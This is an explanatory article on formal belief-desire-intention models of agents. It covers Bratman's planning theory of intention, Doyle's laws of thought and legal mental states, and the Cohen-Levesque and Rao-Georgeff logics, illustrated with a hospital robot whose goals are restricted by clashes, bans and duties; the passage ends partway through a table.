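# Formal models that restrict which goals and intentions an artificial agent may adopt

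## Mental states, goals, intentions and what it means to restrict them

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, an agent is a person, program or robot that acts on what it takes to be true and what it wants. Since the 1980s, researchers have built formal models of agents from a few everyday psychological terms, chiefly belief, desire and intention (BDI). A BDI model describes the combinations of these attitudes that an agent could have and rules some of them out. The reasons for ruling them out vary. A delivery robot cannot sensibly plan to be in two places at once, a programmer may forbid a program to give up a certain belief, and a hospital may close some of its rooms to machines. Theorists can express all of these restrictions in the same way, by specifying which sets of attitudes are permitted.

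### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

A belief is something the agent takes to be true, though it may be false. A desire is something the agent wants to do or bring about. A goal is an outcome the agent has selected to pursue, and an intention is a goal or action the agent has committed to. Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions are all attitudes. These definitions stay close to those that Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg used in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* to explain how an agent gets from what it wants to what it pursues.

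Goals differ from desires mainly in having to be compatible with one another. Dignum and colleagues accept that an agent may be unable to achieve some or all of its desires, and may not know it. Goals usually have to be achievable, individually and jointly. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2018) makes the same distinction. An agent may want both to eat chocolate and to keep to a diet, but the desires it selects to govern its conduct must be compatible, given its beliefs.

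A model should allow desires to conflict, because the agent weighs them when it chooses, and deleting one of two conflicting desires in advance would already make that choice. A desire can also be useful after its plan has failed, because the agent may act on it when a new opportunity turns up. The literature does not distinguish carefully between desires and goals, and the word "desire" in a formula often stands for a goal. Dignum and colleagues point out that Michael Wooldridge, in a 2000 book, first describes desires as things that may conflict and then gives them a logic in which they cannot.

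The classic argument about intentions comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). Bratman imagines wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. He can rationally have both desires, but intending to do both would be irrational, since people form intentions largely to coordinate what they do, and a plan that cannot be carried out does not help with that. Bratman calls a person's intentions weakly consistent if they fit into one plan without internal conflict, and strongly consistent if that plan is also compatible with the person's beliefs. He asks for strong consistency "other things equal".

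A case in the same paper makes this demand harder to apply to goals. A player guides a missile at a target in each of two video games, one with each hand. The games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, and the player knows it. Trying for both is still sensible, because each shot is difficult and a second attempt raises the chance of hitting one. Bratman concludes that a player who hits a target does so intentionally, without having intended to hit that particular one. A designer who requires jointly achievable goals therefore cannot list both targets as goals and has to use something like "hit one of the two" instead.

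Some philosophers deny that an intention is a mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), those who follow Elizabeth Anscombe treat intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it. This view is hard to square with plans that need no preparation, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. BDI models are built on the majority view and store intentions as items in the agent's mind.

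### Bratman's filter of admissibility

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two main reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities, which is easier once they have decided some of what they will do.

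An intention then shapes later reasoning. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he must work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is inadmissible. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he compares those two for speed, convenience and cost. Bratman calls this screening of options a "filter of admissibility".

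The intention to see the friend excludes the limousine from the comparison, even though it might well have been the best way to travel. In this sense an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. A strong desire to see the friend would have been one more consideration to weigh against the convenience of the limousine. The planning theory of intention, which Bratman (1987) developed at book length, is based on this difference.

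Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, made the filter a component of an artificial agent. In their design, one process proposes ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options based on opportunities in its surroundings. A compatibility filter checks each option against the existing plans. The agent then deliberates over the options that pass, weighing them against one another and forming new intentions.

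Filtering out incompatible options saves effort only if checking compatibility takes much less effort than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest that a designer might test only for overlaps in time and place, and they accept filters that are "leaky" (they let some incompatible options through) or "clogged" (they block some compatible ones). Whether an option passes also depends on how much detail the agent has decided. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan to buy a book, since the buyer could use a credit card.

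A second mechanism, the filter override, lets certain problems and opportunities through the filter even when they conflict with a plan, if the designer has marked them as important. The agent then reconsiders the plan and may still decide to keep it.

### Mental states as sets

To state such restrictions exactly, theorists need a way to write down what an attitude is about. They often use possible worlds, each of which is one complete way that things could be. They treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true, so "The parcel arrives by noon" is the set of worlds in which the parcel arrives by noon.

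Joint achievability becomes a matter of overlap. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the propositions that an agent intends to make true, and let B be the set of worlds compatible with its beliefs. Bratman's two conditions then come out roughly as follows:

- weak consistency: p₁ ∩ … ∩ pₙ ≠ ∅
- strong consistency: B ∩ p₁ ∩ … ∩ pₙ ≠ ∅

Checking goals only in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. For example, a robot with only enough charge for two errands can do any two of three but not all three.

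If a proposition is defined by the worlds in which it is true, then "the door is not both locked and guarded" and "the door is unlocked or unguarded" count as one proposition. Yet a person may believe or intend one without the other because they haven't noticed that the two are equivalent. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, raise this problem and observe that a modeller can instead use sentences of a formal language, which are more fine-grained. Singh, in the chapter *Intentions*, regards the problem as inherent in every possible-worlds framework.

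An attitude can be represented as a pair of a content and a type, such as (the parcel arrives by noon, intention). Let M be the set of all attitudes that an agent could have. A mental state is the subset of M that the agent has at one moment. With n possible attitudes there are 2ⁿ possible mental states, most of them incoherent. Terminology varies between authors, and Dietrich and colleagues call a single attitude a "mental state" and the set of attitudes an agent has a "constitution".

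Dietrich and colleagues identify a theory of rationality with the family T of sets it permits. Doyle (1989), in *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, had used the same idea for a different purpose. He noted that in decision theory an agent may have any complete and consistent set of beliefs and preferences. A designer, or the agent itself, may want to forbid some of these sets, for example to keep the agent from making choices that look good now but turn out badly later. Doyle calls the remaining states legal states; the general term is admissible states.

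A restriction is a function R that takes a family F of mental states and returns the admissible ones, so R(F) ⊆ F. In the simplest case, R(F) = F ∩ T for a fixed set T, so whether a state is admissible does not depend on the other states in F. Restrictions of this kind can be applied in any order with the same result. But a rule such as "keep only the largest sets" compares states with one another, so its result can depend on what earlier rules have removed.

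### Where a restriction acts

A designer who wants to stop a robot from adopting the goal of crossing a closed ward can restrict its whole mental state, ruling out every state that contains that goal, however the goal came about. Doyle's laws of thought restrict mental states in this way, through rules about the agent's own mental structure that are "always and immediately followed". Under such rules, a small change may force others. For example, if an agent must have one belief exactly when it lacks another, then adding the missing belief forces it to drop the other, even though it never set out to do so.

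The designer can instead restrict the step at which the agent adopts a goal. Dignum and colleagues describe a process that rejects candidate goals the agent does not believe it can achieve, or drops an old goal to make room for a new one. Bratman's filter applies at a similar step, between option and intention. Checking goals only at adoption takes less computation than checking every state, but it misses later changes. For example, a robot may adopt the goal of delivering a parcel while this is still possible, then learn that a lift failure has made it impossible. The robot is not adopting a new goal, so the check does not run, and the old goal stays unless a separate rule removes it. Formal BDI theories therefore usually include conditions for dropping an intention as well as for adopting one.

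A restriction on actions does not directly restrict an agent's goals. The ward door may not open for robots, or a social law fixed when the system was designed may rule out crossing the ward. The robot can still have the goal of crossing, but it cannot achieve it. If the robot knows that the door will not open, however, the restriction also affects its intentions because, as Singh puts it, an agent has no purpose in intending something it believes to be impossible.

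### Norms, and hard and soft restrictions

Many restrictions come from other people. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission addressed to an agent, though a permission by itself removes no option. *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason, 2016) explains that deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, interprets them through the worlds in which an agent should try to remain. On this reading, something is obligatory if it holds in all of those worlds, prohibited if it holds in none, and permitted if it holds in at least one.

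Thomason considers this only a small part of practical reasoning, which also includes planning, committing and acting. An obligation about the world does not determine what the agent must have in mind. If the parcel has to arrive by noon, a porter might bring it without the robot ever having had that goal. A further principle has to connect the obligation to the agent's mental states. Dietrich and colleagues list a candidate, which philosophers call enkrasia: whoever believes that p is obligatory intends p. They offer it as an example and do not defend it. It applies only to agents that believe p is obligatory, so it requires nothing of an agent that has never heard of the obligation.

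Restrictions also differ in whether the agent can break them. A hard restriction removes an option, as Doyle's laws of thought do. A soft restriction leaves the option in place but discourages it, for example with a sanction or a lower ranking. Obligations in the model of Dignum and colleagues are soft, since they usually carry penalties but leave the agent "freedom of choice". In their example, a software agent that has ordered a book from Amazon can cancel the order but may have to pay a $10 fee.

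The same norm can take either form. For example, a hospital can ban robots from a ward and enforce the ban with a lock or a fine. The lock guarantees that no robot enters, even when someone inside urgently needs what it is carrying. The fine lets a robot enter in such an emergency, but it deters entry only if it exceeds what the robot would gain by entering.

### A worked example

A hospital robot has three candidate goals: to deliver a parcel by noon (D), to recharge at its station until noon (R), and to cross a closed ward sometime during the day (X). The delivery route does not pass through the ward. Each goal is either in the robot's goal set or not, which gives 2³ = 8 possible sets. The rules below are all hard, and each applies to the sets that remain after the previous rules.

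| Rule added | Admissible goal sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | ∅, {D}, {R}, {X}, {D, R}, {D, X}, {R, X}, {D, R, X} | 8 |
| D and R clash | ∅, {D}, {R}, {X}, {D, X}, {R, X} | 6 |
| X is banned | ∅, {D}, {R} | 3 |
| D is a duty | {D} | 1 |
| R is a duty | none | 0 |

Given the robot's beliefs, staying at the station and delivering the parcel are logically incompatible, because it does not do both in any world it considers possible. The ban and the duties are norms that the designer has turned into direct conditions on goals.

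A goal set that satisfies the clash and the ban will still satisfy them if the robot drops a goal. Dietrich and colleagues call a condition with this property a consistency condition. A set that satisfies a duty will still satisfy it if the robot adds a goal, which makes the duty a completeness condition. When only the first duty applies, the robot can repair the empty set by adding D and the set {D, R} by dropping R. When both duties apply, no goal set satisfies all the rules.

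The rules in the table give the same empty result in any order, so it can't be attributed to the last rule alone. The hospital could restore an admissible set by withdrawing either duty, or by using a faster charger to remove the clash. Lifting the ban on the ward would change nothing. The ban would matter if the only route to the patient ran through the ward, because a robot that knew this and intended to deliver the parcel would also have to intend the crossing. The ban would then exclude {D} along with X, and the first duty alone would leave no admissible set.

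Soft duties avoid the dead end. Suppose the clash and the ban remain hard constraints, but the hospital gives the robot a penalty of 5 points for a missed delivery and 2 for a missed recharge. The sets ∅, {D} and {R} are all still allowed, with penalties of 7, 2 and 5 points respectively. A robot that minimises its penalty delivers the parcel and skips the recharge. If the two penalties were equal, {D} and {R} would tie, and the robot would need a further rule to choose between the conflicting goals.

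## Laws of thought that define an agent's legal states

The hospital could impose all of its rules from outside, without the robot having any attitude towards them. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) instead describes agents that hold such rules as intentions of their own. Some of an agent's intentions concern its own mental state, and the agent can only be in a state that satisfies every intention of this kind contained in that state. Because these rules are attitudes like any others, the agent can sometimes adopt or abandon them.

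### Intentions about the agent's own mind

In ideal decision theory, an agent compares all possible actions at every moment and takes the one with the highest expected utility. To apply this to its own thinking, the agent would have to work out at each step which beliefs, desires and intentions would be best to have next. No real agent has the information or time for that, so much of its reasoning has to be automatic. Doyle attributed this automatic reasoning to the restrictions on which states an agent can be in, since the agent makes any further changes they force without deliberating.

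In his theory, a law of thought is an intention that is standing, routine and constitutive. A standing intention stays in force until the agent abandons it. The agent can carry out a routine intention directly with a basic skill, and a constitutive intention is strictly about the agent's own make-up. Pascal's wager involves a different kind of intention. A person who decides to believe in God for the expected payoff intends something about their own mind, but they do so once, and it takes effort.

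Philosophers traditionally called logic the "laws of thought". Doyle objected that no machine can draw all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Restricting the machine to obvious steps does not help much, since a long chain of them can lead to a conclusion that is not obvious. Not everything obvious is a matter of logic, either. Most people find "if today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday" more obvious than most logical truths. Doyle therefore let the laws differ between agents.

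Laws can save an agent effort. Doyle gives the example of his drive to work, for which he packs and starts his car each morning without inspecting it first. He calculates that this is worthwhile whenever pC > c, where p is the probability that the car works, C is the effort of inspecting it and c is the effort of packing and starting it. If an inspection takes 30 minutes and packing and starting the car takes 2, skipping the inspection is worthwhile as long as the car works on more than one morning in fifteen. The driver can do this calculation once and keep the result as a law, such as "believe that the car works unless there is a sign of trouble". Doyle noted that in most AI systems of the 1980s, the designer did the calculation and the program only followed the resulting rule.

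### Closed and consistent sets of attitudes

Doyle writes D for the set of all possible attitudes. D contains beliefs, desires and intentions, along with comparative versions of each: likelihoods (believing one thing more than another), preferences and priorities. The agent's state space is the family of subsets of D that it can be in.

He narrows this family in two stages, with a logic and then with laws. The logic takes the form of an information system, a structure he adapted from the computer scientist Dana Scott. It consists of

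- the set D, whose members Scott calls data objects
- a collection C of finite subsets of D that count as consistent
- an entailment relation ⊢ between consistent finite sets and single attitudes.

These have to satisfy five axioms:

1. Every subset of a consistent set is consistent.
2. Each attitude is consistent on its own.
3. If X ⊢ y, then X ∪ {y} is consistent.
4. A consistent set entails each of its own members.
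5. If Y entails every member of X, and X ⊢ y, then Y ⊢ y.

A set of any size is consistent if all its finite subsets are in C, and closed if it contains everything its finite subsets entail. Every state of the agent must be consistent and closed.

The axioms do not mention truth, so they can also apply to goals and intentions. A designer could stipulate that the intention to give a talk entails the intention to be in the lecture room. The logic can also be so weak that every set is consistent and entails only its own members, in which case every subset of D is a legal state.

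Many options lie between that minimum and full logic, but a designer can't combine them freely. Doyle mentions a notion of consistency that excludes only overt contradictions, meaning sets that contain both x and not-x. He also mentions an entailment relation limited to modus ponens, the step from "x" and "if x then y" to "y". Together, these violate axiom 3, because the set {x, if x then not-x} contains no overt contradiction but entails not-x, and adding not-x produces one. To use both, the designer would also have to exclude sets from which a contradiction follows.

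Some attitudes may follow from the empty set and so belong to every state. Doyle calls these attitudes a fixed background. They need not be logical truths, so a designer can include among them a goal that the agent can never drop.

An information system can make a goal compulsory, or forbid it in combination with others, but it cannot forbid a single goal outright. Axiom 2 makes each attitude consistent on its own, and axioms 3 and 5 keep it consistent when the background is added, so every attitude in D appears in at least one closed and consistent set. If the hospital wants its robot never to have the goal of crossing the closed ward, it must leave that goal out of D or use a law.

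### How a state is bound by its own laws

To add laws, Doyle extends the information system with a meaning function and calls the result a satisfaction system. The function assigns each attitude x a family ⟦x⟧, which contains the subsets of D that satisfy what x requires of the agent's attitudes. A belief about the weather requires nothing of them, so its ⟦x⟧ contains every subset of D. For the law "do not have the goal of crossing the ward", ⟦x⟧ contains exactly the subsets without that goal.

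For a whole set of attitudes X, let ⟦X⟧ be the intersection of ⟦x⟧ for all x in X. Then X is a legal state if

- X is closed and consistent, and
- X ∈ ⟦X⟧.

The second condition tests X only against the laws in X. A robot whose state contains both the ban and the goal of crossing the ward violates the condition, but a state with the goal and without the ban may be legal. To make the ban apply to every state, the designer has to put it in the background. A larger set may contain more laws, so the condition can be harder for it to satisfy.

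A law can also rule itself out. Many sets of attitudes comply with the law "do not hold this law", but none of them contains it, so it never appears in a legal state. This is why X itself must satisfy all the laws in X, and it isn't enough for some set of attitudes to satisfy them.

Although the definition is self-referential, whether X is legal depends only on X, as with any fixed set of permitted states.

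### Simple reasons

Many of the laws that interested Doyle are conditional. He gives everyday examples for each kind of attitude, such as taking an umbrella since it is raining, or liking a fruit salad as long as it has no grapefruit in it. The condition can in principle be anything about the agent's state. Simple reasons use only the presence and absence of particular attitudes. Such a reason has the form "A without B gives c", where A and B are sets of attitudes and c is one attitude. Its meaning is

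⟦A without B gives c⟧ = {X ⊆ D : if A ⊆ X and B ∩ X = ∅, then c ∈ X}.

Suppose an agent has the law "intend to take the umbrella if you believe that it is raining, unless you believe that your coat has a hood". A state complies if it contains the intention, contains the belief about the hood, or lacks the belief that it is raining. The law's meaning does not rank these options, so an agent could obey by giving up a well-founded belief about the rain. It needs a separate principle to steer it away from doing so.

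### Two goals that exclude each other

Let p be the robot's goal of delivering the parcel by noon and q its goal of staying at the charger until noon. The designer declares {p, q} inconsistent and puts two laws in the background:

- r₁: hold p unless you hold q
- r₂: hold q unless you hold p.

Only three sets are closed and consistent: {r₁, r₂}, {p, r₁, r₂} and {q, r₁, r₂}. The first violates both laws because it contains neither goal. The other two are legal, so the robot must have exactly one of the goals, but the laws do not determine which.

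If the two laws were optional rather than part of the background, there would be twelve closed and consistent sets, one for each combination of a goal, or no goal, with any selection of the laws. Nine of these would be legal, including the empty set, which contains no law to break.

If r₂ is removed and r₁ stays in the background, {q, r₁} is still legal, even though no law calls for q any more. This is because r₁ requires p only when q is absent, so the presence of q satisfies it. The laws r₁ and r₂ exclude the same sets of goals, namely those that contain neither p nor q.

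The states in the table do not include the laws themselves. The last column uses a stricter test, which allows a goal only if some law gives the agent that goal in that state.

| Background laws | Legal goal sets | Legal goal sets with support for every goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | ∅, {p}, {q} | ∅ |
| Hold p unless q; hold q unless p | {p}, {q} | {p}, {q} |
| Hold p unless q | {p}, {q} | {p} |
| Hold p | {p} | {p} |
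| Hold p; hold q | none | none |

The last row, like the hospital's two duties, leaves the agent with no possible state. A logic alone could not produce this result, because the background of an information system is always closed and consistent, but a designer who adds laws can specify such an agent. If the unconditional laws were optional, the robot could still be in a legal state as long as it gave up at least one of them.

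### Legal goals without support

The stricter test resembles default logic, a formal system Raymond Reiter published in 1980 for drawing conclusions that hold unless other information contradicts them. In default logic, "hold p unless q" becomes the rule "if not-q is consistent with what you accept, conclude p". A solution, which Reiter called an extension, contains only what follows from the starting facts and the rules that apply. Given only this rule and the fact that p and q exclude each other, the only extension contains p. It doesn't contain q, because q doesn't follow from the fact or the rule.

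Doyle (1994), in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, traced the difference to two principles of his reason maintenance system, a 1976 program that labelled each attitude "in" or "out". Under its principle of stability, an attitude was in if and only if at least one reason for it was valid. A satisfaction system imposes only half of this condition. The agent must hold the conclusion of every valid reason, but it may also hold attitudes for which it has no valid reason.

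The program's other principle, groundedness, rules out circular support. Suppose an agent has the laws "intend to book the room if you intend to give the talk" and "intend to give the talk if you intend to book the room". A state with both intentions meets the stability principle, since each intention has a valid reason. But neither intention has any support apart from the other, so groundedness excludes the state.

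Whether goals need support depends on the restriction's purpose. People often want things for no further reason, and a designer who only wants to prevent bad combinations can permit such goals. A designer who wants to trace each of a robot's goals to an instruction needs both parts of stability and groundedness. Any goal the designer gives the robot directly would then need its own unconditional law.

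Doyle nevertheless thought that default logic was the wrong way to describe simple reasons. A program can quickly check whether an attitude is present, but testing whether a statement is consistent with everything the agent accepts may be very slow or impossible. Logical encodings also make it hard to describe an agent that keeps working with inconsistent information, and they treat rules about desires and intentions as if they were about beliefs. He accepted part of the blame because he had developed one of the first such logics with Drew McDermott.

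An agent with many interlocking laws can quickly check whether a state is legal but may struggle to find a legal one. A simple reason is satisfied when some member of A is absent, some member of B is present, or c is present. A ban on a combination is satisfied when at least one of its members is absent. Finding a state that meets a list of such conditions is the satisfiability problem of propositional logic, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

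### Accommodation

An agent that changes only one attitude may leave its state space. If the robot holds p under the laws r₁ and r₂ and decides to adopt q, adding q alone would give it two inconsistent goals, so it also has to drop p. If it instead decides to drop p, it has to adopt q. Doyle calls these additional, unintended changes accommodation. When only one accommodation is possible, as here, he regards it as automatic reasoning.

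More often there are several. Let X be the current state and i the intention that the agent is carrying out. The candidates for the next state are

Γ = {Y : Y is in the state space, and the change from X to Y carries out i}.

Γ can include states that differ drastically from X. If an agent intends to adopt one belief, Γ may include a state that contains only that belief, and the agent would lose everything else it had in mind. Doyle therefore considers conservative accommodation, which selects the members of Γ that are closest to X. He describes two ways to compare distances. In the first, Y is closer to X than Z is if everything that changes between X and Y also changes between X and Z, but not the reverse. The second counts the changes, and the state with fewer changes is closer.

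Comparing sets of changes by size and by inclusion can give different answers. Suppose a robot can make room for a new goal by dropping one old goal, a, or by dropping two others, b and c. Dropping a is better by size, but both options are acceptable by inclusion because neither set of changes contains the other.

Both methods treat all attitudes as equally valuable, which Doyle found unsatisfactory. Someone who has to give up either Newton's laws or a neighbour's gossip should not be indifferent between them. In rational accommodation, the agent chooses which attitudes to keep based on its preferences about them. This could stop the agent with the umbrella from giving up its belief about the rain.

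An agent's preferences may change along with its state. Doyle distinguishes predicted conservatism, which ranks candidate states by the preferences in the current state, from ratified conservatism, which accepts a candidate only if its own preferences rank it at least as high as every other candidate. More than one candidate may pass this second test. If there are only two candidates and each contains a preference for the other, neither passes, and the agent has no ratified choice.

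Two years later, Doyle's *Rational Belief Revision* (1990) returned to the role of preferences. It argued that the leading postulates for changing beliefs were too demanding because they required a single correct revision and a complete ranking of all propositions. Doyle allowed ties and let an agent have many partial preferences that may conflict. But he also proved that no method of revision based on partial preferences meets all the conditions he would expect of a rational way to combine them.

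### Laws about changes and clashes between them

Other laws govern how an agent moves from one state to the next. A typical one has a condition, a set of attitudes to add and a set to delete, like the rules in the expert systems of the time. For example, a law might require a robot to adopt the goal of recharging whenever it believes its battery is low.

A change of state is lawful if it satisfies all the laws about changes in the state the agent is leaving. The laws about states that apply are those in the state the agent enters, so an agent can escape an optional law about states by moving to a state that doesn't contain it. A law about changes can prevent such a move. If the agent adopts the law "the next state must contain this law", every lawful change will preserve it, making an amendable rule permanent. Doyle allowed for agents that amend their initial laws. He treated laws about changes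 more briefly than laws about states because an exact account would have to describe whole histories of the agent.

Such laws can conflict in two ways. First, one law may add a goal, such as recharging, that another deletes. Doyle calls a set of rules compatible if no applicable rule adds an attitude that another deletes. Second, even compatible rules can be impossible to follow together. For example, if no legal state contains both goals p and q, a law that adds p and a law that adds q are compatible, but the agent cannot follow both.

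Doyle's first remedy is to postpone one of the laws by assigning a priority. He argues that conflicts between intentions are often less serious than conflicts between beliefs, because intentions may conflict only because their order hasn't been agreed. A robot cannot deliver and recharge at the same time, but it may be able to do one after the other. However, if the postponed law is conditional, its condition may no longer hold by the time the agent gets to it, so the agent never carries it out.

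If priorities do not resolve a conflict between laws, the agent can use preferences to choose a consistent subset of the laws to follow, much as it might act on a consistent subset of its conflicting desires. To keep this choice manageable, Doyle reserves some simple preferences for it and has the agent's logic guarantee that they do not contradict one another. Programs of the period resolved conflicts between rules in similar ways, such as preferring the more specific rule or the one listed earlier.

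In 1994, Doyle distinguished laws from preferences more sharply. An admissible state must satisfy all of its laws, but it cannot be expected to satisfy all of its preferences, so at most it can be required to be optimal. A state is optimal within a range of alternatives if, whenever an alternative contains a preference for itself over that state, the state also contains a preference for itself over the alternative. Doyle did not make optimality a general requirement, because which states are optimal depends on the range of alternatives, and he knew of no natural way to choose that range.

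### Agents made of many parts

Doyle also applied the theory to agents with parts, including committees, companies and minds made up of several subsystems. He calls each of these a body. At any moment a body has members, a state space and a current state, and its attitudes may include laws about its members. For example, a law might forbid two particular members from belonging to the body at the same time, or require the body to believe whatever all its members believe.

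A body's state does not include its members' states, so a body can satisfy its own internal laws while some of its members do not comply with what it requires of them. Doyle calls the states of such members illegal with respect to that body. Suppose the hospital robot belongs to a delivery team, which requires each member to have the goal p, and to an energy-saving group, which requires each member to have the goal q. Since the robot cannot have both goals, its state is illegal with respect to at least one of the two bodies, even if it obeys all its own laws.

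A law of thought is a hard restriction within a single agent, but the same kind of law between bodies is like a norm in that a member can violate it. Doyle attaches no sanction to the violation, but he counts the whole arrangement as legal only if it satisfies every constitutive law of every body. In the example, this is impossible until the robot leaves a group or one of the groups changes its law.

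One body's laws can also determine which intentions are constitutive for another body. Besides requiring the goal p, the hospital could turn the robot's own intention to keep p into a law of thought, which the robot would have to obey in every state that contained that intention.

### Whether logic could replace the laws

Doyle left open whether, for every satisfaction system, some information system has exactly the same states, either as all of its closed and consistent sets or as only the largest of them. If so, a designer could replace any collection of laws with suitable rules of consistency and entailment.

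If the states must be the same sets of attitudes, the answer is no, and one law is enough to show it. Let p and q now be compatible goals, and let r be the background law "hold p unless you hold q". The legal states are {p, r}, {q, r} and {p, q, r}. In any information system, the intersection of two closed and consistent sets is also closed and consistent. The intersection of {p, r} and {q, r} is {r}, which is not legal, so the legal states cannot be all the closed and consistent sets. They cannot be the largest ones either, because {p, r} is a subset of {p, q, r}.

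If a theorist may relabel the states, the answer becomes yes, but only trivially. As long as at least one state is legal, the theorist can treat each legal state as a single data object and declare any two of them inconsistent. The largest consistent sets then correspond exactly to the legal states. But this information system no longer shows which beliefs and goals a state contains, and building it requires already knowing all the legal states. A useful replacement would have to show the individual attitudes and be easier to work with than the laws.

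Doyle's 1994 theory uses logic and laws together with a bounding system, which is a list or other specification of permitted sets. An agent's basic constitution combines all three, and its admissible states must satisfy each one. Doyle also considered how much of a state one must inspect to check a law. A simple reason with finite conditions depends on a few attitudes. But if D is infinite, inspecting a finite part of it cannot show that a state violates even the simple requirement to contain at least one attitude.

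Doyle (2010), in *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change*, still represented mental states with a set D of beliefs, desires, preferences, intentions and reasons, but now to estimate how hard it is to change someone's mind. His description of beliefs allows a person to hold both a belief and its opposite, or neither, so consistency is no longer built in, and a theorist who wants it has to add it as a further condition.

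## Logical limits on intentions set by beliefs and goals

Doyle let each agent have its own laws of thought. Around 1990, other researchers looked for axioms that every rational agent should satisfy, whatever it believed or wanted. Such axioms restrict which beliefs, goals and intentions an agent can have together. For example, they might rule out the goal of catching a train that the agent is certain it will miss. The two best-known systems, one by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque and the other by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, were both attempts to formalise Bratman's theory of intention.

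### Attitudes as sets of worlds

Let B again be the set of worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs, and let G be the set of worlds that fit its goals. The agent believes φ, written BEL(φ), if φ is true in every world in B. It has φ as a goal, written GOAL(φ), if φ is true in every world in G. Adding worlds to B or G can therefore remove beliefs or goals but not add them. An agent that doesn't know whether it is raining has both rainy and dry worlds in B, so it believes neither that it is raining nor that it is dry.

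This method restricts mental states even without axioms linking the attitudes. If G is not empty, the agent's goals cannot contradict one another. Its goals are also closed under implication: if it has both φ and φ → ψ as goals, it also has ψ as a goal, because ψ is true in every world where the other two are. The agent believes all logical truths and has them as goals, because they hold in every world.

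If an agent intends everything that its intentions entail, a robot that intends to deliver a parcel also intends to "deliver the parcel or burn it". Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) accept it as a consequence of the usual semantics, but note that a weaker semantics would partly solve it.

### Cohen and Levesque: intention as a persistent goal

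Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, treat each world as a single timeline. B is the set of timelines that the agent believes it may be on, and G is the set it prefers. The agent chooses G from within B, a condition known as realism (G ⊆ B). Whatever is true throughout B is therefore true throughout G, so BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ). For example, an agent that believes the sun will rise tomorrow also has the sunrise as a goal.

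This is strange if a goal is something the agent works towards, but less so if GOAL(φ) only means that φ is true in every future the agent has chosen. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes the operator as a realistic preference, meaning a desire that the agent has filtered through its beliefs about what can happen.

Cohen and Levesque do not give intentions a set of worlds of their own. They define them in three steps, which Meyer and colleagues simplify as follows:

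- An agent has φ as an achievement goal if it has the goal that φ is eventually true and believes that φ is false now.
- It has φ as a persistent goal if it has φ as an achievement goal and will keep it until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
- It intends φ if φ is a persistent goal and the agent believes that it will at some point perform an action after which φ is true.

The original definition also lets an agent drop a persistent goal for some other specified reason. For example, a student locked out of a dormitory may plan to climb the wall, but no longer needs to once somebody opens the door.

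The first step excludes permanent facts. An agent that already believes the earth is round cannot have its roundness as an achievement goal. Future events are harder to exclude. In the simplified version, the last step requires only that φ be true after the action, not that the action cause φ. A night guard who expects to be walking around the building just before dawn could therefore count as intending the sunrise.

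Munindar Singh raised related objections, which *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) describes and tries to answer. Cohen and Levesque proved that an agent's persistent goals come about under certain conditions, but Singh argued that these conditions do not require the agent to do anything to achieve its goals. He also showed that an agent cannot intend to repeat an action it has just completed, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes to be false, and the agent now believes that it has done the action. The definition therefore excludes sensible mental states, such as intending to knock on a door again after knocking once. Creel revises the definitions and adds an operator for the achievement of expectations.

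### Rao and Georgeff: a separate set of worlds for intentions

Rao and Georgeff agree with Bratman that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. They add a third set of worlds, I, so that INTEND(φ) means that φ is true in every world in I.

Their worlds are trees instead of timelines. Each tree has one past and many possible futures, and its branches are the choices open to the agent. If the agent is uncertain about its surroundings, B contains several trees. Rao and Georgeff compare this with a decision tree, in which some forks are the agent's choices and others are chance events. The choices become branches within one world, while each chance outcome becomes a separate world.

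Two operators describe the futures in a tree. A statement is optional if it is true on at least one path and inevitable if it is true on every path. If a patient can choose whether to visit the dentist, the visit is optional but not inevitable.

An agent forms goals by cutting branches it does not want from the trees it considers possible. It then forms intentions by cutting further branches. If g ⊑ b means that g is what remains of b after such cuts, the conditions on worlds are:

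- for every b in B there is a g in G such that g ⊑ b
- for every g in G there is an i in I such that i ⊑ g.

These limits correspond to the axioms GOAL(α) → BEL(α) and INTEND(α) → GOAL(α). Here α must not claim that anything is inevitable, except within the agent's beliefs, goals or intentions. The restriction on α is necessary because cutting branches cannot create a new path, but it can make something inevitable by removing the alternatives. An agent that has the goal of making its parcel's arrival inevitable must therefore believe that the parcel can arrive, but need not believe that it will.

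Another axiom, INTEND(φ) → BEL(INTEND(φ)), excludes intentions that the agent is unaware of. Under a further axiom, an agent that intends to do a basic action now must attempt it, although the attempt may fail. Meyer and colleagues find this too strict, since an agent might reasonably put the action off.

### Three kinds of realism

Rao and Georgeff call their condition on beliefs and goals strong realism. Meyer and colleagues use the same name for Cohen and Levesque's condition, although the two formulas are nearly the reverse of each other. The table follows Rao and Georgeff's usage. It also includes weak realism, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to David Sadek. Weak realism requires only that at least one world fits both the agent's beliefs and its goals.

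| Condition | Formula | Condition on worlds | A state it forbids | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
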